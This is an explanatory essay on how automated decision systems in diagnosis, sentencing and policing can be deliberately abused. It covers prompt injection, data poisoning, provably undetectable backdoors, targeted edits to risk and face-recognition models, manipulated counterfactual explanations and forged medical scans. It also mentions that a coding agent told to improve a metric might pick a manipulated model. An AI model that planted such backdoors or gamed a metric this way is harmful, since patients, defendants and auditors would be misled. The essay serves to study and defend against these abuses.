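# How machine learning in diagnosis, sentencing and policing can be abused, and the safeguards proposed

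## What these systems decide, and who could abuse them

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, often with a human's approval. Hospitals use these systems to read scans and suggest treatments, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and police forces use them to identify people in photographs. Many rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples rather than from a programmer. These systems can be wrong or biased without anyone intending it. People can also abuse them by deliberately using or altering them to harm or favour someone.

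Practice Fusion, a San Francisco supplier of medical-records software, has admitted to doing so. It took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to build an on-screen alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped to design it, according to the US Department of Justice's January 2020 settlement announcement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

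The alert appeared when a patient met set criteria, and the government's account doesn't describe it as machine learning. It had no awareness and no aims. In *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*, a 2016 column for *Nature*, Jim Davies argued that keeping an AI from becoming conscious would not keep it from being able to do harm, since viruses are dangerous but wholly unconscious. Davies was thinking mostly of future superintelligent systems that pursue badly chosen goals. The software in hospitals and courts doesn't need goals to do harm either, because people supply the intention. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, compare an AI in a criminal's hands to a burglar's crowbar. They knew of no publicly disclosed AI system that someone had built or altered for a malicious purpose, and used an invented example of a delivery drone that drops its parcel on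 a person.

### What is in use in late 2026

In January 2026 Utah announced a partnership with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions without a physician. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, put the planned list at almost 200 drugs, including antidepressants and anticlotting agents. Software from a second company, Nolla Health, now issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how physician review of these prescriptions is reduced in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027. Nolla's software can choose only from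 preapproved treatments, which limits what an abuser could make it do.

Two more Utah pilots, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic-floor exercise plans, had not started by early October. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). It remains unclear how the experiment fits with federal law. In the ASCO article, the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needs federal review.

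Courts mostly use AI to inform or assist their work. Amnesty International's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems*, a 2025 submission to a United Nations expert, describes the use of risk scores in numerous US states and the growing use of algorithms in sentencing across jurisdictions. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or fall ill. Estonian courts have two AI tools for everyday work, neither of which decides cases. Portuguese authorities opened an inquiry into allegations that judges had improperly used AI to draft rulings.

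Face recognition is older and more widespread. The FBI ran over 390,000 searches with it between 2011 and 2019, according to *AI for Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2021). Courts now regularly hear cases about its failures. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for check fraud after a false match. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

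### From data to decision

When a patient has a chest scan, the hospital's archive stores the image with the patient's name and history. A model trained on thousands of older, labelled scans then returns a number, say 0.7, for the likelihood of a tumour. A rule turns that number into a recommendation, for example by flagging any scan that scores above 0.5, and a radiologist looks at the flagged scan and signs the report.

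A risk score reaches a judge in a similar way. Someone enters the defendant's answers and criminal record, a formula or trained model produces a score, and a rule sorts the score into a band such as "low" or "high". The judge may see little more than the band. In face matching, the model compares a still from a camera with a gallery of licence or arrest photographs and ranks the photographs by resemblance. A rule sets how close a photograph must be to appear on the list, and an officer decides what to do with the names.

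So someone could interfere in six places: the input, the stored record, the training data, the model, the rule and the human sign-off. The best-known attacks on machine learning occur at three of these. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, defines these attacks roughly as follows.

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often so slightly that a human wouldn't notice, to make a finished model misclassify it. Researchers have used specially made glasses to get face recognition to misidentify the wearer.
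- Prompt injection works on language models, which take in instructions and material to be processed as one stream of text. An attacker puts text into the material, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker need not be the person using the model: reported cases include hidden text in court filings.
- Data poisoning means planting false examples in the data from which a model learns, or changing examples already there.
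- A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen signal is present. The signal has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise the model's ordinary performance would suffer and users would grow suspicious. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or by changing the model or its code directly.

Altering a stored record takes no knowledge of machine learning. A clerk who adds a false conviction to a file, or a hacker who swaps the photograph beside a name, can get a false answer from the model without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. Researchers have shown in experiments that they can also tamper with medical scans.

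The rule that turns a score into a decision gets less attention than it deserves. Suppose "high risk" begins at 7 on a ten-point scale and an official lowers it to 5. Everyone with a 5 or a 6 is now high-risk, though nothing about them, their records or the model has changed. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker might have, covering training data, labels, model parameters, source code, inputs and queries, but changing the threshold is not among them. Practice Fusion's alert was corrupt because of its rule. The Justice Department alleged that drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind the firm's alerts, set the criteria for showing them and in some cases wrote the text. US immigration authorities also altered a detention tool, which then stopped recommending release.

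The remaining check is the person who signs off on the decision. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation when they should not, weakens this check even where nobody means harm. In Osorio's case, according to the complaint, the police department's policy treated a face match as a lead and never as an identification, and the detective failed to verify the match properly. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same habit in a Florida force. Baker and colleagues point out that the more control a human exerts at the moment of use, the less the operator gains from the machine's speed, a trade-off that no policy removes.

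### Who has access to what

The operator is the body that runs the system, such as a hospital, court, police force or ministry. It has lawful access to nearly everything and can change a threshold by sending a memo. Because it doesn't need to break in, it doesn't set off any security alarms.

An insider works for the operator or its suppliers and misuses the access that comes with the job. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who poisons the training data so that certain applicants score higher. An intruder is an outsider who breaks into the system or its data. A party to the case (a patient, a defendant, a prosecutor, an insurer) usually controls only what they submit. The paper's other example is a loan applicant in a similar position, who manipulates an application to force an approval.

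The table shows the access each would ordinarily have. The entries are inferred, and do not mean that anyone has carried out the attack.

| Point of alteration | Operator | Insider | Intruder | Party to the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Decides what to collect | Can swap or edit a file before analysis | Can alter data in transit | Submits images, documents and answers |
| Stored record | Full access | Can edit what their login allows | Can edit after a break-in | Can ask for corrections |
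| Training data | Chooses it | Can plant examples if the job involves data | Can plant examples after a break-in, or in public data | Only if the system learns from submissions |
| Model | Buys, commissions or retrains it | Engineers and suppliers' staff | Can replace it after a deep break-in | None |
| Rule | Sets it | Staff who manage the settings | Can change settings after a break-in | None |
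| Human sign-off | Instructs and rewards reviewers | May be the reviewer | Needs a stolen login | Persuasion or a bribe |

What an attacker can do depends on knowledge of the system as well as access to it. An operator can usually inspect the whole system, while a party to the case may know nothing about how it works but still be able to attack it. Vassilev and colleagues consider attacks that need no inside knowledge the most practical kind, because they go through the same interface as normal use.

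A single case can also involve more than one of the four kinds of actor. Practice Fusion ran the platform, independent doctors made the decisions, and the opioid company had no access until it paid for it. Similarly, a government can compel a supplier, and an intruder can recruit a clerk.

### Telling abuse from error and bias

Suppose a judge refuses a woman bail because her risk score is 8. A clerk may have merged her file with a namesake's, which would be an error. The model may have learned from arrests in a heavily policed district and so overrates the risk posed by everyone who lives there, which would be unintended bias. Or someone with a grudge may have edited her record, which would be abuse. She and her lawyer would see the same score in each case, and may not be able to see much more because, as Amnesty International notes, commercial secrecy and the complexity of the models often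 keep the basis of a score from the defence.

In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas distinguishes deliberate from unintentional discrimination. A firm that wants to turn away customers of one race can use their taste in music as a proxy for race, in which case the prejudice comes from the firm and not from the data mining. His example of unintentional discrimination is Street Bump, an app Boston used to collect pothole reports from the motion sensors in drivers' phones. Fewer people in poor districts owned smartphones, so the data would tend to show fewer potholes there, even if nobody intended it. But an official who wanted to deny those districts repairs could adopt the app knowing this and use the data as justification.

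An innocent explanation is nearly always available, which helps a deliberate abuser. Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, observe that even unintentional discrimination by an algorithm can be unusually hard to trace to its source or to explain to a court. The people affected may not suspect anything worse than a mistake. When Bosri and colleagues gave 777 Americans scenarios about insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages, participants tended to regard manipulated outcomes as failures of accuracy. Someone who thinks the machine got it wrong will probably ask for a recalculation, which will give the same answer if it uses the same falsified record.

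On present evidence, the wrongful arrests should count as errors rather than abuse. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. Her complaint alleges that North Dakota police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest, which is an allegation of carelessness rather than malice. Still, these cases show that a false match can put a person in jail, and an officer acting in bad faith could exploit that weakness.

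The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) describes an innocuous-looking pop-up in Practice Fusion's software that asked about pain and offered a menu of options ranging from a referral to an opioid prescription. The proof of intent came from court papers, which showed that Practice Fusion and the drugmaker had circulated new federal guidelines favouring treatment without opioids and had left those recommendations out of the alert. Even a doctor who noticed that the menu was poor medicine could not have told from it that someone had paid for it.

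### What software changes

Doctors took money to prescribe, and judges and officers took bribes, long before computers. But a corrupt doctor can harm only their own patients, while Practice Fusion's platform reached roughly 30,000 practices. The alert went off about 230 million times between 2016 and spring 2019. Laine and Doctor (2020), in an opinion piece for the health news site STAT, report that the alert led to more than 700,000 "pain care plans" in 2016 and 2017, of which 20% to 33% involved opioids. We can't tell from these figures how many of the patients would have received opioids anyway, so the harm is uncertain.

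As far as anyone has shown, the people who signed the prescriptions were also honest. A pharmacist or colleague may notice a pattern in one corrupt doctor's prescriptions, but here the pattern was spread across tens of thousands of offices, and each doctor saw only a small piece of it. Abuse aimed at one person could be even harder to notice, because a system that treats everyone else correctly will still have good overall accuracy.

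An auditor with a preserved copy of a program can rerun a case with one fact changed, which should help investigators and is impossible with a bribed judge. But the copy has to match the program as it was when the abuse happened, and that can be difficult to get. In Schneider and Breitinger's hypothetical drone attack, the culprit restores the original settings after the parcel has dropped, so an investigator who seizes the drone finds what looks like an ordinary delivery drone.

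## What theory shows about hiding a targeted decision in a model

Someone could have arranged one defendant's score even if an investigator tests an exact copy of the scoring program on thousands of old cases and finds it as accurate as its maker promised. Computer scientists have proved this for several kinds of model, and for some of them no practical test of the copy would reveal the change. The evidence consists of proofs and experiments on public data, and none of it documents a real victim.

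### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two honest teams who train models on the same court records will rarely produce the same model. One team might drop incomplete records while the other fills in the gaps, they might choose different types of model, and training usually involves random numbers. Their models may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular defendant, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

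The researchers define "equally accurate" by choosing a measure of error, called the loss, and computing it on cases held out from training. The model with the lowest loss, L*, is the reference. Another model counts as near-equal if its loss is at most (1 + ε) × L*, where ε is a tolerance that the researchers set. If ε is 1% and the reference loss is 0.200, every model with a loss up to 0.202 qualifies. The set of near-equal models is called the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

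A common loss for yes-or-no outcomes such as rearrest is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.20 on 1,000 people and assigns a probability of 0.3 to one person whom police never rearrest. That prediction adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the total squared error. If someone changes it to 0.7, it adds 0.49 instead, so the total rises by 0.40 and the average by 0.0004, or 0.2% of the score. If the court treats anyone above 0.5 as high-risk, the change moves this person from low risk to high and uses one fifth of the increase that a 1% tolerance allows.

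If police had later rearrested the person, the same change would have improved the score. If the person isn't among the 1,000 test cases, the score doesn't change. In a test set of 200 people, the change would use up the whole tolerance, while in one of 100,000 it would disappear in rounding.

### Editing a model, or picking one

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways someone could deliberately exploit this slack. In what the paper calls hard manipulation, an abuser could train a model normally and then edit its parameters to change one person's result. In soft manipulation, the abuser could train many models by defensible methods and pick one that gives the desired result, without editing any parameters.

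Their theorem concerns editing a common type of model, which turns a person's data into a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. According to the theorem, someone who can change the weights can move any one person's prediction to any value the model can produce, without moving anyone else's in the scored data, if and only if no person's list is a weighted sum of other people's lists. People with identical lists always move together. In practice, this means the model needs at least as many adjustable weights as there are distinct lists in the data.

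In a model built from decision trees, whether an edit can change one person's score alone depends on how the trees group people. Each tree sorts a person into one of its leaves, each leaf carries a number, and the person's score is the sum of the numbers on their leaves. Suppose the first tree puts Ann and Ben in one leaf and Carl in another, while the second puts Ann and Carl together and Ben alone. Adding 1 to the leaf Ann shares with Ben and subtracting 1 from Ben's leaf in the second tree raises Ann's score by 1 and leaves Ben's and Carl's unchanged. If there is also a Dora, who shares Carl's leaf in the first tree and Ben's in the second, the same edit lowers her score by 1, and no other edit to the numbers in these two trees can change Ann's score alone. A third tree that put Ann with Dora, and Ben with Carl, would make it possible again.

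Chou and colleagues tried both methods on four public datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, is named after a commercial risk tool and covers 5,278 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained their own models on these records to predict rearrest within two years, so their results apply to those models and not to the tool that courts use.

To test editing, they started from a tree-based model within 1% of the reference and calculated an edit for each person in the validation data, the part set aside for comparing models. They could reverse the decision for every COMPAS defendant in that data, and could push 91% to an extreme score of 0.9 or 0.1 without leaving the 1% tolerance. To test picking, they trained more than 2,000 models per dataset, varying the model type, the data preparation and the random numbers. On COMPAS, 275 models fell within the tolerance. For 38.4% of the 563 defendants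 in the test data, at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. That share fell to 22.9% when the researchers also required models to do well on ranking, on calibration (whether predicted probabilities match actual rates) and on a comparison of outcomes by sex and race.

| Dataset and what it predicts | Reversible by picking, Brier score only | Reversible by picking, several measures | Movable to an extreme score by editing |
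|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: rearrest | 38.4% | 22.9% | 91% |
| HELOC: repayment of US home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% | 99.9% |
| Adult: income in the 1994 US census | 4.6% | 3.4% | 99.9% |
| German credit: good or bad credit risk | 48.5% | 35.0% | 30% |

The picking figures count everyone whose decision would be reversed by at least one model within the tolerance. No single model reverses 38.4% of the decisions, but an abuser with one target needs to reverse only one. Picking reached a larger share of people on smaller datasets, even though only 26 candidates fell within the tolerance on the German data, the smallest of the four. Editing a model to produce an extreme score was hardest on the German data, where the error is averaged over only 200 people and each person therefore has a large effect on it. Even at a stricter tolerance of 0.1%, picking could still reverse the decision for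 a quarter of the COMPAS defendants.

Editing is powerful but easy to notice. Meeting the size condition on COMPAS required a model with 24,000 trees and more than 600,000 leaves to predict rearrest from a handful of facts about each defendant. Anyone who opened the file would wonder why the model was so large. Simple tools are protected because they are too small to meet the condition. A scoring sheet that awards points for ten facts has only ten weights, and changing the points for one fact changes the score of everyone who shares it.

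Picking is weaker, since there may be no suitable model for a given target, but it is much easier to deny. The abuser can hand over the code and data, and anyone who reruns them will get the same model but won't see the ones the abuser discarded. Each choice along the way could have an innocent reason. Chou and colleagues add that a coding agent told only to improve some number might make such a pick without anyone intending it.

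Face recognition models can also be edited to target particular people. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) altered only the last layer of a model, using photographs of the people they wanted to affect. After they targeted ten celebrities one at a time, the model failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity 97% to 98% of the time. Another edit made it match photographs of Morgan Freeman with photographs of Scarlett Johansson in 98% of comparisons. Accuracy on everyone else usually fell by less than 0.05%.

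The targets didn't have to wear or do anything unusual. In a police system, the first edit would hide a wanted person from the cameras, and the second could place an innocent person at the scene of someone else's crime. Zehavi and colleagues made these edits in a laboratory, on a public model. They also found a way to detect such an edit, and then a version that escapes detection.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

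While these edits fix one person's result in advance, a backdoor lets its owner decide later whose result to change. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that orders a loan model from an outside company. The company keeps a secret key and uses it to sell applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. A supplier of risk scores could sell low scores in the same way, or an accomplice in the clerk's office could use the key to raise an enemy's score.

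The first proof applies to any model. The supplier adds a routine that checks whether one part of each input is a valid digital signature for another part. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature. Ordinary records almost never contain one, so the model behaves normally on them. The key holder can alter a record slightly to include a valid signature, and the routine then overrides the model's answer.

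An auditor who can only submit queries can't feasibly find even one input on which this model differs from a clean one. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption or a stronger one. But the signature check is in the model's code, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it from someone who can read that code.

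The second proof covers an auditor who sees every weight and all the training data, and it applies to a method called random Fourier features. The model computes many cosines, each from a random combination of the person's data, and training decides only how much weight each cosine gets. A dishonest supplier draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but is secretly aligned with a key. Adding the key to a person's record shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every cosine changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the verdict flips.

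An auditor who could quickly tell the doctored numbers from genuine ones could also quickly solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers, relies on the same kind of problem. Researchers believe these problems are hard but haven't proved it, so the result depends on that assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

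The supplier in the second proof can run the exact training program the customer ordered, on the customer's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers, so a customer who checked every other step would not detect the tampering. But the supplier alters every record by adding the same key, so anyone who sees one altered record and its original can recover the key by subtracting the original from the altered version.

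Four years later, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second kind with ordinary scientific software. Their backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The key flipped 87% of decisions, and more than 99% after they changed one setting. They could not tell the two models apart with any of six statistical comparisons. This is modest support for undetectability, because their models took at most 128 input numbers and nobody has shown that the lattice problem is hard at that size. Collins and colleagues also note that an owner who used the key repeatedly might leave a pattern in the log of submitted records.

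In their results, a random key flipped 49% of decisions, which suggests that the model was so unstable that an outsider could have flipped a given decision within a few tries. More generally, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the owner of the 2022 lattice backdoor has no real advantage, since someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better. The 2022 proof therefore shows that a supplier can hide a key, but not that the key lets the supplier do anything others can't.

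Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling the backdoored model from one without the backdoor. The backdoor's key lets its owner change an input considerably while the output stays almost the same. This would help someone who wants to keep a system from detecting a change, but it doesn't let the owner choose the system's decision.

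In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to the ones people buy. They planted backdoors in finished image classifiers of standard designs. On one common set of test images, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than chance at identifying the affected models. The proof that the backdoors are undetectable assumes that it is infeasible to find a faint pattern hidden in a few unknown coordinates of noisy data.

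It also compares the backdoored model with a deliberately noisy copy of the original rather than the original itself. The backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a buyer who knew how well the original performed might notice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the idea to modern image networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

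A backdoor can also target specific people. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to choose which returns its staff will examine. The supplier has hidden in it a blacklist of people who will be audited whatever they file and a whitelist of people who won't be audited. The paper proves that, for some tasks, a backdoor can be removed without first finding it if the true pattern in the data is simple enough.

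### Explanations that hide unequal treatment

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have turned a person's bad score into a good one, such as a smaller loan or a longer time in a job. Auditors also use these explanations to check whether a model is fair. If women on average need to change much more than men to get a loan, the model is probably treating them unfairly.

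Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that pass this check and still favour one group. Common methods look for the smallest change to a record that would reverse the decision. They search step by step and stop when no small step improves the result, so where the search stops depends on where it starts. The researchers exploited this by training their models so that a search from an ordinary record found only a large change, while a search from a slightly altered record found a small one. In one illustration, the alteration adds half a year to a man's age. An auditor who compares men and women using ordinary records sees that both need similar changes to qualify. The operator, who knows the alteration, can offer men a much easier way to qualify.

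On data about loans and violent crime, the alteration made the changes required of the favoured group 2 to 20 times smaller without reducing the models' accuracy. The trick exploits the step-by-step search, so it may not work on explanations produced in other ways, and it favours a group rather than a chosen individual. Still, it undermines one of the few things a person can ask for without seeing the model. A defendant told that finishing a treatment programme would lower his score can't know whether the operator offered someone else an easier condition.

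### What an abuser would need

All of these methods except changing digits and altering records work inside the model, and even those two require someone to have prepared the model first, so only suppliers, operators, engineers and intruders who have broken in deeply can use them. Such people often have simpler options. Chou and colleagues observe that a firm can just falsify the output where nobody requires disclosure. An official who can lower a threshold or edit a criminal record has little need for methods based on lattice problems. The elaborate methods become attractive when someone will inspect the model and the abuser needs it to pass.

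To target someone by editing or choosing a model, the abuser also needs that person's data, or a good guess at it, before settling on the model. The data must then not change much before the decision. A backdoor avoids these requirements, but someone has to alter the person's record each time. In either case, a judge or doctor may still overrule the result.

It is unknown whether anyone has done any of this to a patient or defendant. Chou and colleagues say it may be impossible to tell how often people exploit near-equal models, and they argue only that the means and the incentive exist. The lack of reported cases isn't very reassuring, because a well-chosen model would leave little to report, but it isn't evidence of abuse either.

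A party to a case has no access to the model, but can try to learn how it responds and adapt to it. In *The Danger of Reverse-Engineering of Automated Judicial Decision-Making Systems*, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2020) argue that courts should limit machine learning where human rights are at stake. Their two reasons are that a model trained on past judgments favours the status quo and that people could reverse-engineer it. They acknowledge that both problems exist with human judges, and discuss how software might make them worse.

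*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes models of each magistrate judge who hears misdemeanour bail cases in Harris County, Texas. Researchers trained the models on court data to find out whether each judge follows something like a formula. They want to improve bail decisions, but a litigant could use the same technique to prepare a case. The technique should work better on software than on a judge, because a fixed model normally gives the same answer to the same facts, and a single model may decide cases across a whole state.

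Some people could exploit this more easily than others. A defendant sees one decision, while a prosecutor's office or an insurer sees thousands and can look for patterns in them. The Harris County researchers list criminal history, age and charge type as examples of what a formula-like rule might use. A defendant can't change their criminal history or age, but the prosecutor usually chooses the charge. A prosecutor who learned that one charge pushes defendants over the threshold for detention, and a similar charge doesn't, could get someone detained by choosing the first, without altering the model or falsifying anything in the file.

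## Experiments on tampering with medical AI

A medical scan is a computer file, so someone with access to the file can change what the scan shows. Since at least 2018, researchers have tested the effects of tampering, first with medical images and later with the language models that answer medical questions. They used archived, public or invented cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the results.

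### Images that fool the software

For *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three models similar to well-known medical systems. The first detected damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, the second detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in photographs of skin. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 91%, 95% and 88% respectively.

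The researchers then turned the test images into adversarial examples. A model calculates its answer from the pixels, so someone with a copy of the model can work out which tiny changes would push the answer the wrong way. The altered images looked unchanged to a person, but all three models got every one wrong, with almost complete confidence.

An attacker may not have a copy of the model. To simulate this, the researchers trained a second model of the same standard design, altered images to fool it, and then tested the original model on those images. The skin model was still right 38% of the time, the chest model 15% and the retina model almost never. Medicine may be especially vulnerable because most of its successful imaging systems at the time started from the same few published designs.

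They also designed a patch that fools a model when added to any image. It cut accuracy to below 10%, even on models the attacker had no copy of. The patch is easy to see, but an attacker could fix it to the camera's lens, altering the image before any software could protect it.

Finlayson and colleagues spend much of the paper on who would profit from tampering. By one estimate, fraud cost American health care $272 billion in 2011, and many doctors earn more by doing more procedures. They cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer tried to prevent such fraud by using a model to check from a photograph whether surgery was necessary, a dishonest dermatologist could alter the photographs so that the model always classified surgery as necessary. The dermatologist could also alter only the photographs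 of borderline cases, where a human reviewer would struggle to show that the model was wrong.

Insurers could cheat too. An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model found diabetic damage could alter mildly positive images to pay for fewer operations. A company testing a cancer drug could alter scans so that the software measured smaller tumours. Patients could have needless surgery or go without surgery they need, even though they aren't the target in any of these examples.

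The examples are hypothetical, and they depend on an insurer or regulator treating a model's answer as proof. It would also be simpler for the fraudster to submit a sick patient's image under a healthy patient's name. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could catch a swap by comparing the image with the patient's earlier ones. This comparison wouldn't catch a slight alteration, because the image would still be recognisably the patient's.

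A doctor who looks at one of these slightly altered images still sees what the original showed. The attack is therefore most useful where no one looks at the image, or where the person looking defers to the software.

### Images that fool the radiologist too

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, instead made visible changes to CT scans, using software that adds lung tumours or removes them. The software uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces fake images and the other classifies images as real or fake. Training the two against each other makes the fakes more realistic. The software redraws a small block of the scan so that the new tissue fits the surrounding anatomy. The researchers trained it on 888 freely available scans.

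Some of the motives they list involve a specific victim. A rival could add fake signs of cancer to a political candidate's scan, hoping the candidate would withdraw, and someone who wanted a patient dead could remove a real tumour from the patient's scan. They also mention people who would alter their own scans to claim on insurance.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, took part in the trial. They first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing the trial's purpose. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of these, removed tumours from another 30 and left 20 unchanged. The radiologists then learned about the attack and looked for signs of it in 20 more scans, ten of them altered.

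Before the warning, the radiologists found cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and passed 94% of the patients with removed tumours as healthy, according to the paper's headline figures. The paper's patient-by-patient results give a slightly lower figure for removals, 90% (81 of 90 readings). The three radiologists made only one mistake on the 20 untouched scans, so poor reading doesn't explain the errors. They judged that all the added tumours needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. One radiologist noticed some noise where a tumour had been, but nobody reported anything else unusual.

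The warning helped, but not much. The paper's introduction gives misdiagnosis rates after the warning of 60% for added tumours and 87% for removed ones, while its results section gives 70% and 90%. Both pairs of figures are rough, since this part of the trial included only five scans of each kind. In both, the warning helped more with added tumours, perhaps because a removed tumour leaves little to examine. The radiologists also mistook some authentic findings for fakes and had little confidence in their answers, so one who suspected tampering might well not report it.

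Mirsky and colleagues gave the same scans to a screening model that had won a $1 million competition. They write that it misdiagnosed all the tampered patients, but their table shows that it still flagged 4 of the 30 whose tumours they had removed. The model was therefore wrong about 56 of the 60 tampered patients, and a hospital that used it as a second reader would have gained little protection.

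To find out whether an attacker needed machine learning, the researchers used a simple program to paste real tumours from other patients into ten scans. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fake, but also mistook three of ten authentic scans for fakes. So in 2019, making a convincing forgery automatically took some skill.

With a hospital's permission, the team also tested whether an outsider could get at its scans. They entered the radiology department at night while cleaners had the doors open and, in 30 seconds, connected a small computer between the CT scanner and the hospital's network. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which the hospital sent unencrypted. Within ten minutes the device had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. The supplier of the hospital's image archive, which had over 2,000 installations, told the team that encrypting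 this traffic was "not common practice". The test covered one hospital several years ago, and the team altered no real patient's scan there, but it is rare evidence that an attacker could get the access that researchers assume in most other experiments.

### Fakes from general-purpose image generators

An abuser no longer has to train a special model to fake an X-ray, because ChatGPT can make one. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study in *Radiology* in which 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them real. Some of the fakes came from ChatGPT and others from RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers developed to generate chest X-rays.

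The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% identified AI-generated images. After learning that the set contained fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better. Four language models scored between 57% and 85% on the same task, and GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, failed to detect some of them.

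The lead researcher, Mickael Tordjman, said the fakes often looked too perfect, with smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures. Those clues may be disappearing. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two newer generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Its four radiologists knew they were looking for fakes, but caught only 45% of them and wrongly rejected 8% of the real X-rays.

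The radiologists caught 56% of the fakes when the generator worked from a written description alone, but only 34% when it used a description to add disease to a healthy person's real X-ray. The second method is closer to tampering, since most of the anatomy comes from a real person. Wang and colleagues warn that people could use it on their own X-rays to support a false insurance or disability claim. Presumably someone with access to another patient's X-ray could alter that too.

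Four-fifths of the images in this study were fake, a far higher share than a hospital would see. If one X-ray in 10,000 were forged and radiologists performed as they did here, they would wrongly suspect about 760 real X-rays in every 10,000 and have less than an even chance of catching the forgery. Hospitals could hardly investigate so many false alarms, so asking radiologists to look out for fakes would be a weak defence by itself. Both papers recommend technical measures such as digital signatures.

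Neither study measured misdiagnosis. The radiologists only had to say whether an image was real, and Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the generated diseases were medically correct. CT-GAN is older and smaller, but it is better evidence on whether a forgery would lead to the wrong diagnosis.

### Hidden text in a medical conversation

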